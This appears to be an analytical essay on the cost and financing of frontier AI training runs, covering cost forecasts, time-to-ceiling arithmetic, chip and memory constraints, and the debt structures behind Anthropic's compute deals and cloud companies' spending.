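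Even if Grok 4 cost twice as much as estimated, Amodei's forecast of $10 billion for 2025 was about ten times too high for a single run. It would be much closer to the price of the hardware a company had to buy. If the run had lasted three months, it would have needed about 114,000 H100s, which would cost some $6 billion at $28,000 per chip plus the usual additions for servers and networking. The forecast would also be close if Amodei meant a whole research programme, since Epoch AI put OpenAI's research compute at about $9 billion in 2025. But Cottier and colleagues took his 2024 remark to mean amortised cost, and the wording about a single training run supports that interpretation.

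There is less evidence for 2026. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold after inflation between GPT-4 and July 2026, to about $400 million. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The company said that this was its largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

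OpenAI has not said how long the run took. If 100,000 chips ran for 90 days at $2 to $4 an hour each, the run cost between $430 million and $860 million. The duration and hourly price are assumptions, and the true cost could well exceed $1 billion. But to reach $10 billion at $4 an hour, OpenAI would have had to run 100,000 chips for almost three years, or a million chips for more than three months.

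Forecasts based on past trends came closer. Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million, assumed that costs would grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, and expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. At that rate, the most expensive model would have cost about $740 million in July 2026, less than twice the highest cost in Poleg's data. At a factor of 3.5 a year, it would have cost $2.6 billion. GPT-4 was unusually expensive for its time, so any projection that starts from it is too high.

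Extrapolation could also produce large errors. In the 2023 study, the trend for large-scale systems implied that one would cost only $80 million at the beginning of 2030, but Grok 4's estimated cost in 2025 was already several times that. Cottier did not rely on that trend and, after adjusting for likely biases in the data, partly by intuition, predicted that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% range of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Grok 4's estimated cost is well inside that range.

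A tenfold rise between March 2023 and July 2026 is roughly a doubling each year, which is slower than either of the main frontier trends. Missing data may explain some of the slowdown, but some of it was real, because developers found a cheaper way to improve their models.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the training that follows it. New reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning then made post-training far more productive. With these techniques, according to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

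Epoch AI's illustrative costs for GPT-4.5 are $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for later training. At those costs, tripling later training would add only $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling pretraining. Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. A model as good as GPT-4.5 would then need $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, about a ninth of the original total. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

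OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but that would have taken longer because every attempt at a task is slower and more expensive with a larger model. The company would also have needed more experiments and more high-quality training tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI did as much reinforcement learning as it could on a smaller model and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025.

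This explanation is an outside reconstruction, since OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. One estimate was that compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, spending of $2 million on reinforcement learning would reach $200 million in eight months, and tripling it again would then cost as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected the cheap gains to run out within about a year and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run, which fits that prediction.

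OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

### Spending by whole companies

AI companies' total compute spending has grown faster than the cost of the largest known training run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, this spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That quarter's spending equals almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 level, while the cost of the most expensive known training run rose only about tenfold.

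Other figures for Anthropic agree with this rate. The expense in its stock-market filing rose by a factor of 3.8 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the company spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, about 16 times as much as in 2023, or a factor of 4 a year. This estimate is less reliable than the filing, because Epoch AI based it on press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections.

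OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly but from a higher level. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Both companies' spending has grown faster than the chip market as a whole. Quarterly sales of the AI chips in Epoch AI's price data grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

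The company totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate how fast spending on model development has grown. OpenAI's research compute grew by a factor of about 1.8 between 2024 and 2025, compared with 3 for its overall compute spending. Anthropic's growth rate is also high partly because the company was so small in 2023. Still, the totals matter more for developers' budgets than the cost of any single training run.

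## When rising costs would exceed budgets, chips and power

Costs that double or triple every year reach any fixed budget fairly soon, and a short formula gives the date. Training also takes chips, memory and electricity, which can run short while a developer still has money to spend because factories and power stations take years to build.

### How long until costs reach a ceiling

Suppose the most expensive training run costs C today and the cost multiplies by g each year. After t years, a run costs C × gᵗ. To find when this equals a budget B, set C × gᵗ = B, divide both sides by C and take logarithms:

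t = ln(B/C) ÷ ln(g).

The US economy produces about $32 trillion a year, so a ceiling of 1% of US output, for example, would be $320 billion. That is 213 times the cost of a $1.5 billion training run in 2026. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, they reach the ceiling in ln(213) ÷ ln(2.4) = 6.1 years, in 2032. At a factor of 3.5, they reach it in ln(213) ÷ ln(3.5) = 4.3 years, in late 2030.

The growth rate affects the date when costs reach the ceiling more than the starting cost or the ceiling does. The $1.5 billion starting cost is on the high side, since the most expensive run in public data as of July 2026 cost about $400 million. Starting from that lower figure delays the date by 1.5 years at the slower growth rate and 1.1 years at the faster one. Economic growth of 3% a year raises the ceiling, but delays the date by less than three months. If costs rose by only 50% a year, they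 would take 13 years to reach the ceiling.

A company also has to pay for the research behind the final run. Final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. At that ratio, a $1.5 billion run implies a research compute budget of $15 billion. That is roughly in line with Anthropic's spending, which appears to have been $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026, or $13 billion a year. Multiplying the starting cost by ten brings forward the date when costs exceed budgets by ln(10) ÷ ln(g), which is 2.6 years at the slower rate and 1.8 at the faster one. Including the purchase price of the hardware brings the date forward further. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip.

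| What counts as the cost | Cost in 2026 | Years to $320 billion at 2.4 times a year | At 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, low estimate | $0.4 billion | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Final run, high estimate | $1.5 billion | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| One company's research compute | $15 billion | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| A one-gigawatt data centre, bought outright | $38 billion | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The last two rows use the growth rate of final-run costs for these larger budgets, which may grow more slowly. If research compute spending grew only 1.8-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, a $15 billion budget would take 5.2 years to reach the ceiling.

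### Why forecasters use 1% of output

The ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output is a guess about how much a society would be willing to spend. Ajeya Cotra used it in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years until it reached the ceiling. After that, it would grow only as fast as the largest economy. The precedents were the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. A country that expected a training run to produce transformative AI might spend on a similar scale.

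Cotra's figure for 2025 was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4, that year's most expensive known run. But a doubling every two years is slower than any of the recent frontier trends, and at that rate costs would not reach the ceiling until the early 2040s.

Ben Cottier used the same threshold, then $233 billion, in the 2023 study for Epoch AI. If the trend for all systems continued, costs would reach it in 2032. Cottier's best guess was 2040, with a 90% range of 2033 to 2062, because he expected cost growth to slow to a factor of 1.6 a year after 2025. So far it has not slowed that much.

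The precedents only loosely support a ceiling of 1% of output. Carey, who used the same ceiling in 2018, cites a source that puts the Manhattan Project's cost at nearly 1% of US output in 1945. But that total covered three years, so the average was about a third of 1% a year. NASA's whole budget peaked at $4.5 billion in 1966, or 0.55% of output. Both were also government programmes that did not have to earn their money back. Lennart Heim, who led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Meyer that to justify spending 1% of output on one run, "the capabilities need to be quite good."

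However, companies worldwide were on course in 2026 to spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, about 3% of US output. Investors will clearly spend more than 1% when they expect a return, although this money pays for many data centres, which also serve customers. Raising the ceiling for a single run to 3% would delay the dates above by about a year.

### How earlier projections turned out

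Three earlier projections used the same kind of arithmetic, the first of them Carey's. Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined OpenAI's post *AI and Compute* in a paper of the same title and asked when the cost of the largest training run would exceed total US economic output. Heim asked the same question in 2023.

| Projection | Starting cost | Yearly growth factor | Ceiling | Date reached |
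|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, private company | $10 million in 2018 | 5.2–7.7 | $20 billion | 2022–2023 |
| Carey, government | $10 million in 2018 | 5.2–7.7 | $200 billion | 2023–2024 |
| Lohn and Musser | $450 million at the end of 2021 | 11.5 | All US output | June 2026 |
| Heim | $40 million in 2023 (inferred) | 3.1 (inferred) | All US output | Mid-2030s |

Costs stayed far below Carey's ceilings. GPT-4 cost $40 million in 2023, 1/500 of what Carey thought a private company could spend. Carey had described the dates as upper bounds and warned that the trend might stop sooner, so the low costs don't contradict the argument, but Carey didn't indicate how soon the trend would end. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post from 2021, the trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it.

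By contrast, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a US House committee in 2018 that the company expected the growth to continue for five more years using proven hardware. That would have meant a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by the middle of 2023. Two years later, Grok 4 used less than 1% of that. Carey called the prediction bold because, by his own figures, no private company could have paid for such a run.

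Lohn and Musser started from a hypothetical model costing $450 million, the trend's implied cost for the largest run at the end of 2021. They assumed that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year, at a constant price. US output of $26 trillion is about 58,000 times the starting cost, so the formula gives ln(58,000) ÷ ln(11.5) = 4.5 years, which reproduces their result of mid-2026. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the date would have moved only to May 2027. Chips would have run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 a single run would have required every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

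They concluded that the trend would have to break within two or three years, and suspected that it already had. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. They were right about the break, but less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on scaling, and thought that coordinating so many processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger runs. At the time, one of the largest language models had used 4,480 chips. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000, and the compute used in the largest runs has kept growing about fivefold a year.

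To go from GPT-4's $40 million in 2023 to US output of $27 trillion by Heim's date of 2035, training costs would have to grow 3.1 times a year. If Heim meant the purchase price of the hardware, which was $800 million for GPT-4, they would have to grow 2.4 times a year. Both rates are within the range that researchers have measured, but the known costs have risen more slowly. At 3.1 times a year, the most expensive run would have cost about $1.7 billion by July 2026, four times the highest public estimate. If costs only doubled each year from that estimate, they would not overtake US output until the early 2040s.

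The long-range arithmetic was sound in all three cases. Carey, like Lohn and Musser, arrived at such early dates by using a growth rate from a short and exceptional period. *Projecting compute trends in machine learning* (2022) repeated Carey's analysis with compute doubling every six months, or fourfold a year. It found that the trend could last another 8 years if chips improved slowly, 12 if moderately and 18 if fast, and described the slow case as the most likely. That case puts the limit at about 2030, close to the dates the formula gives with current data.

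### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Frontier companies have been able to grow faster than the supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. Josh You examines how long this can last in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the computing power of the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of that year, and the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half. Other AI companies, cloud customers and recommendation systems used much of the rest.

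OpenAI had pointed to a similar reserve in 2018. At the time, most neural-network computing went into running models, so companies could move some of those chips to training. Companies can also draw on a rival's chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in 2025.

To show how quickly this room could disappear, You supposes that two companies hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 a year:

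20% → 27% → 36% → 47% → 63% → 84%.

They would control all of it after 5.6 years. If the five largest developers started with half and grew at the same rates, they would control all of it after 2.4 years.

You calls the example naive, and his estimates of each company's share are tentative. The companies' growth may also slow before they reach the limit. OpenAI expected its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold, although each gigawatt would also provide more compute as chips improved.

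Once frontier compute can no longer take up a larger share of the world's supply, it can grow only as fast as that supply. If chip price-performance rises by 49% a year, fourfold annual growth in compute would require capital expenditure on AI to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7 each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current US output. By comparison, the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. You concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

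But slower scaling would not stop progress. You expects no "wall" in 2029, because companies could keep adding chips with a constant budget, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still find better methods with the compute they had. Adding chips on a constant budget would have a large effect. Suppose the stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year and annual spending then stays flat, while price-performance rises by 49% a year. If we ignore chips that wear out, the stock doubles in the first year and grows by a factor of 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Growth would take many years to fall to 49% a year, the rate at which new chips improve.

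### How scarcity raises prices

Developers compete for the same chips, so prices can rise long before any developer reaches its budget limit. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. After such a rise, a developer would pay 6.5 times as much for five times the compute on the same kind of chip, compared with 3.4 times as much if compute per dollar had instead risen by 49%. Companies with their own chips or long contracts avoid most of this increase, and newer chips offset some of it for everyone else.

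Memory is the tightest part of the supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that this memory accounted for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. At that share, a 50% increase in memory prices would raise component costs by more than 30%. If the seller passed on only that extra cost, the chip's price would rise by a smaller percentage, because it also includes a large profit margin.

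Three companies make most of this memory, and they cannot expand quickly. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for conventional memory rose by around 90% in the first quarter of 2026 as these companies shifted production towards AI chips and servers. Significant new capacity will arrive only in 2027 and 2028, and the leadership of SK Hynix, one of the three, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. Until new factories open, higher prices mainly determine which buyers get the existing memory.

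Almost all of the money for a data centre has to be spent in advance. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip, but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. A budget of 1% of US output would therefore pay for about 8.4 gigawatts. Expanding from 1.9 to 12 gigawatts over two years, as OpenAI's forecast might imply, would take roughly $380 billion of construction and equipment, though OpenAI rents most of its capacity and its partners would raise much of the capital. Delays add to the cost because chips lose value, by an assumed 28% a year, even while they wait for a power connection.

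### What chips and power could support by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated these physical limits. It identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, as the main constraints on chip production at the time. Given manufacturers' expansion plans, it projected that by 2030 a developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips for one training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 20 million to 400 million chips, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A developer willing to pay for new power stations could also get much more electricity, but would have to plan three to five years ahead.

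The time-to-ceiling formula also applies to these limits, with FLOP in place of dollars. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it reaches the chip limit of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030, or by late 2028 at the low end of the estimate. Training may therefore reach the chip limit at about the same time as the 1% budget ceiling, or somewhat earlier.

The central estimate still looks reasonable. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If that total doubled each year, it would reach 320 million by the end of 2029, and a training run using the equivalent of 100 million H100s would need almost a third of all the AI chips sold by then. If the total tripled each year, the run would need about 6% of them. The warning about memory was also well founded, given the shortage that followed.

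In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when the largest cluster costs $200 billion to buy. A year earlier, Epoch AI had projected $140 billion for 2030, in what its director described to Meyer as a naive extrapolation. In the conservative scenario, AI disappoints, developers finish the clusters already under construction, and investment in the largest one levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect trillions in revenue and the largest cluster costs $1 trillion.

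These scenarios already allow for some physical limits. Epoch AI added up the electricity that all the projected runs would require in 2030, found the total unreasonably high in both the median and the aggressive scenario, and lowered its investment figures. In the median scenario, shortages of power and chips limit investment growth to 20% a year after 2030. If price-performance still rose by 49% a year and training runs stayed the same length, training compute would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.49 ≈ 1.8 a year, compared with 4.6 before.

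At the lower rate, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would take about 16 years. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, it argues, pretraining would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's scaling.

A government could move some of this growth forward. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a US project that pools private companies' chips and spends about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. It finds that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, even with limited power. That is 400 times the compute used for Grok 4. Fivefold yearly growth would reach that level in the spring of 2029, so the project would put the United States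 a little over a year ahead of the trend.

### Cost scenarios for 2030

Matsuoka expects much slower growth. In his scenario, published in July 2026, a frontier run costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if the memory shortage lasts. He assumes that training compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year while the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, or by 10% under the shortage. Four years of growth then give

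$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ = $18.5 billion,

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.90)⁴ = $38.4 billion.

The least conventional input is the compute growth factor of 2.5, which is half the factor of 5 that Epoch AI has measured. Because the factor applies four times, using 5 instead multiplies the final cost by 16. The table shows the cost in 2030 for different combinations, all starting from $1.5 billion. The 33% fall in the last column equals a 49% annual rise in price-performance.

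| Yearly growth in compute | Cost per operation falls 10% a year | Falls 25% a year | Falls 33% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | $38 billion | $18 billion | $12 billion |
| 4 times | $252 billion | $122 billion | $78 billion |
| 5 times | $615 billion | $297 billion | $190 billion |

Prices may end up higher than even the shortage case assumes, since chip rental prices rose in 2026. If the cost per operation stayed flat for four years while compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, a run would end up costing $59 billion. The starting figure is probably too high, though. Starting from the public estimate of $400 million for mid-2026, Matsuoka's two cases would end at $5 billion and $10 billion.

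His growth rate for total cost is easier to defend than his growth rate for compute. Total cost grows by a factor of 1.9 a year in the main case and 2.25 in the shortage case, close to the yearly doubling in the public data since GPT-4. At those rates, a run would cost 1% of US output by about 2034 in the main case and 2033 in the shortage case. If compute instead kept growing fivefold a year while the cost of an operation fell by 25% a year, a run would cost almost 1% of US output by 2030.

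## How frontier training is paid for today

Frontier developers pay for training with revenue from customers, money from shareholders and debt. Other companies take on much of that debt to buy chips, which they rent to the developers for several years. Renting has allowed Anthropic to plan for hardware worth more than five times its yearly revenue, but it must pay the rent whether or not its revenue keeps growing.

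### From customers to a cluster

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 gives the clearest view of where the money goes. Customers paid the company $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage, according to Kahn. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion. Anthropic bought very little hardware itself, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its capital expenditure at only $482 million. It pays to use chips and data centres owned by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

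Anthropic has spent little of the money it raised from shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The unspent cash still matters, because a supplier that must wait years for its rent is more willing to accept a young company as a customer if it has a large bank balance.

Some shareholders are also suppliers. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes how Amazon also offers a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Part of Amazon's investment can therefore return to it as payment for the use of its data centres.

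Renting works because it spreads the price of the hardware over the years in which the hardware earns money. Anthropic's largest chip deal covers $34.5 billion of equipment on a five-year lease. If the average interest rate is 6% and the payments are equal, the yearly payment is

$34.5 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $8.2 billion.

A three-month training run on all of these chips would cost about $2 billion in rent. For the rest of the lease, Anthropic could use the chips for experiments, other models and serving paying customers. The company needs enough income to cover the rent, but someone else has to raise the $34.5 billion.

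### Anthropic's $50 billion plan

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Investors arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so the case is a good test of whether investors will lend against future revenue.

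In the chip deal, Anthropic has promised to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years. AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. It is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction, so the lease, the chips and the debt stay separate from the parties' other business. Anthropic's payments go towards interest and repayment, and if they stop, the lenders have a claim on the chips. The lenders, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so that the debt never far exceeds the collateral.

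The debt has three parts, called tranches, with different claims on the vehicle's money:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply TPUs, profits from each system that Anthropic uses. It backs the deal with its credit rating but does not provide the $30 billion itself. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and must then cover what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

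The data centres are financed in a similar way. At each of the five sites, a separate company borrows to build the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which provides the capacity to Anthropic. The sites have a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, which the developer TeraWulf is building with $3.2 billion of debt, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

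### What the interest rates say about risk

Lenders to tranche B receive 2.75 percentage points more than lenders to A2, for a loan to the same company against the same equipment. A simple calculation turns this gap into a probability. Suppose A2 is safe, and a B lender loses everything if Anthropic defaults. The two loans have the same expected return when the yearly chance of default, p, satisfies

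(1 − p) × 1.085 = 1.0575,

which gives p = 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. If B lenders expected to recover half of their money, the figures would be 5.1% and 23%.

These probabilities are probably higher than the lenders' own estimates, because investors also want to be paid for bearing uncertainty. Still, the figures suggest that lenders in early 2026 saw default as a real but unlikely possibility.

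Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's support, because A2 has both that support and an earlier place in the queue than B. On $24 billion, that is at most $660 million of interest a year. This estimate assumes that investors would have bought the whole $24 billion without Broadcom's support at 8.5% or less. They took only $4.5 billion on those terms, 13% of the total, and nobody knows what rate would have attracted the rest.

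Lake Mariner's debt pays 7.75% interest despite Google's support. A rent guarantee is of limited use until the building exists, and Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the conditions attached to the support.

These deals concentrate risk in the suppliers. Suppose Anthropic repays a fifth of the chip debt each year and defaults after two years, and the equipment loses 28% of its value a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed. The equipment would then be worth $17.9 billion, and the senior lenders would still be owed $18 billion. Broadcom would lose almost nothing, while the B lenders would lose their remaining $2.7 billion. But the most likely cause of a default is a slump in demand for AI, which would also make used chips sell for much less. If the equipment sold for half of that $17.9 billion, Broadcom would owe about $9 billion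 while its own chip orders were falling.

The risk grows with the size of the deals. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier developers by the end of 2028. That would take up to $690 billion of debt at the price of the first deal. If Broadcom supported the same share of this debt as in the first deal, its exposure could approach $580 billion, minus whatever the developers had repaid by then. Lenders would have to consider whether Broadcom itself could pay long before its exposure reached that level.

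### Revenue, losses and commitments

Revenue has so far grown fast enough to make the gamble look sensible. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares run rates, which extend recent revenue to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The $8.2 billion yearly rent calculated above would have taken nearly all of Anthropic's revenue when it announced its plan, but only about an eighth of it by July.

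The two companies' figures are not fully comparable. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives.

Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Its revenue more than doubled from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, then rose 45% to $16.8 billion in the third. Annualized, the third-quarter figure is $67 billion, barely above the rate Anthropic had reportedly reached in July. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and expects growth to pick up again. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from 67 cents at the end of 2025 to about $2.08 in the second quarter, then fell to about $1.70 in the third, when it was buying a lot of expensive short-term compute.

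Anthropic's filing shows a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Most of the loss involved no cash. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and when the company's value rose, it had to record the notes' higher value as a loss. Without this and other items such as staff pay in shares, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. Leaving out share-based pay makes the result look better than it should, since researchers receive so much of it. But Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

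OpenAI has delayed its own share sale, probably until 2027 (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*), so outsiders know less about its losses. We can make a rough estimate from its commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Suppose its annualized revenue rose steadily from about $21 billion in January to $50 billion in December, though the December figure is a guess. Its revenue for the year would be about $35 billion, which is $15 billion less than its compute spending, before paying any staff. Revenue would have to grow much faster than this to cover the compute.

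Anthropic's future commitments are far larger than its current spending. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. Kahn's total, which includes chip leases, is up to $750 billion, and Mowshowitz's is roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over five to ten years, the $441 billion alone would be $44 billion to $88 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. Most customers have made no similar commitments to Anthropic, and many can reduce their use or leave at short notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

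Whether revenue will grow enough depends partly on why it grew so fast in 2026. You and Bye think coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness late in 2025, as chatbots did with ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and then threefold in 2024. Growth could slow in the same way this time unless models cross further thresholds, such as taking on large projects or office work outside programming. However, the two companies' combined revenue had grown 3.5-fold by August 2026, from a base already 14 times as large as at the start of 2024.

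### Research and customers need the same chips

A chip that is training a model cannot serve customers at the same time. Developers therefore have to divide their compute between research, which may bring in revenue later, and customers, who pay now. This was partly why OpenAI gave GPT-5 less pretraining than GPT-4.5.

The immediate return on serving customers can be very high. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $6.80 for each dollar spent. If it had shifted a tenth of the roughly $6.5 billion it spent on other compute to serving customers, and earned the same return, its revenue would have risen by $4.4 billion.

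The real gain would be smaller, because the company would probably have to lower its prices to sell that much more. It would also fall behind in research and could lose customers, who can quickly switch to a better model. Still, research compute gives a developer some protection when money is tight, because the developer can postpone a training run and sell the capacity while it looks for funds.

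SpaceX already earns income from clusters it built for its own models by renting capacity at its Colossus data centres to Anthropic. The contract runs to May 2029, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic can therefore cut this spending more easily than its spending under most of its other contracts, but it could also lose the chips with only 90 days' notice.

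Moving compute from research to paid use only helps if customers want to buy more of it. If investors become less willing to fund a developer but demand stays strong, the developer can keep operating by selling the compute it had used for research. If demand falls, it would have no customers for that compute, and cutting research would save little cash because it would still owe rent on the idle chips. It would then have less income to spend on training and would be able to borrow less to make up the difference.

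### Cloud companies are spending more than they earn

The large cloud companies buy most of the hardware that developers rent, so training also depends on their finances. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

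Free cash flow, the cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was negative at three of the four largest companies in that quarter. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, puts it at −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet, −$2.1 billion for Meta and $18.6 billion for Microsoft. Their combined free cash flow was about −$26 billion. Temporary factors affected some of these figures. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of TPUs to sell, while late deliveries lowered Microsoft's spending.

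Negative free cash flow is different from a loss, since the companies pay for data centres now and collect revenue from them for years. Demand was also strong. Revenue from cloud services grew 39% over the previous year at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. But the companies now need outside money to keep expanding at the same pace. The four spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. If their spending and cash flow had been equal at that level and continued on Epoch AI's trends, the gap a year later would be

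$840 billion × (1.70 − 1.23) ≈ $395 billion a year.

That is close to the $420 billion that Goldman Sachs expects large cloud companies to borrow in 2027. After two years of the same trends, the gap would be almost $1.2 trillion a year.

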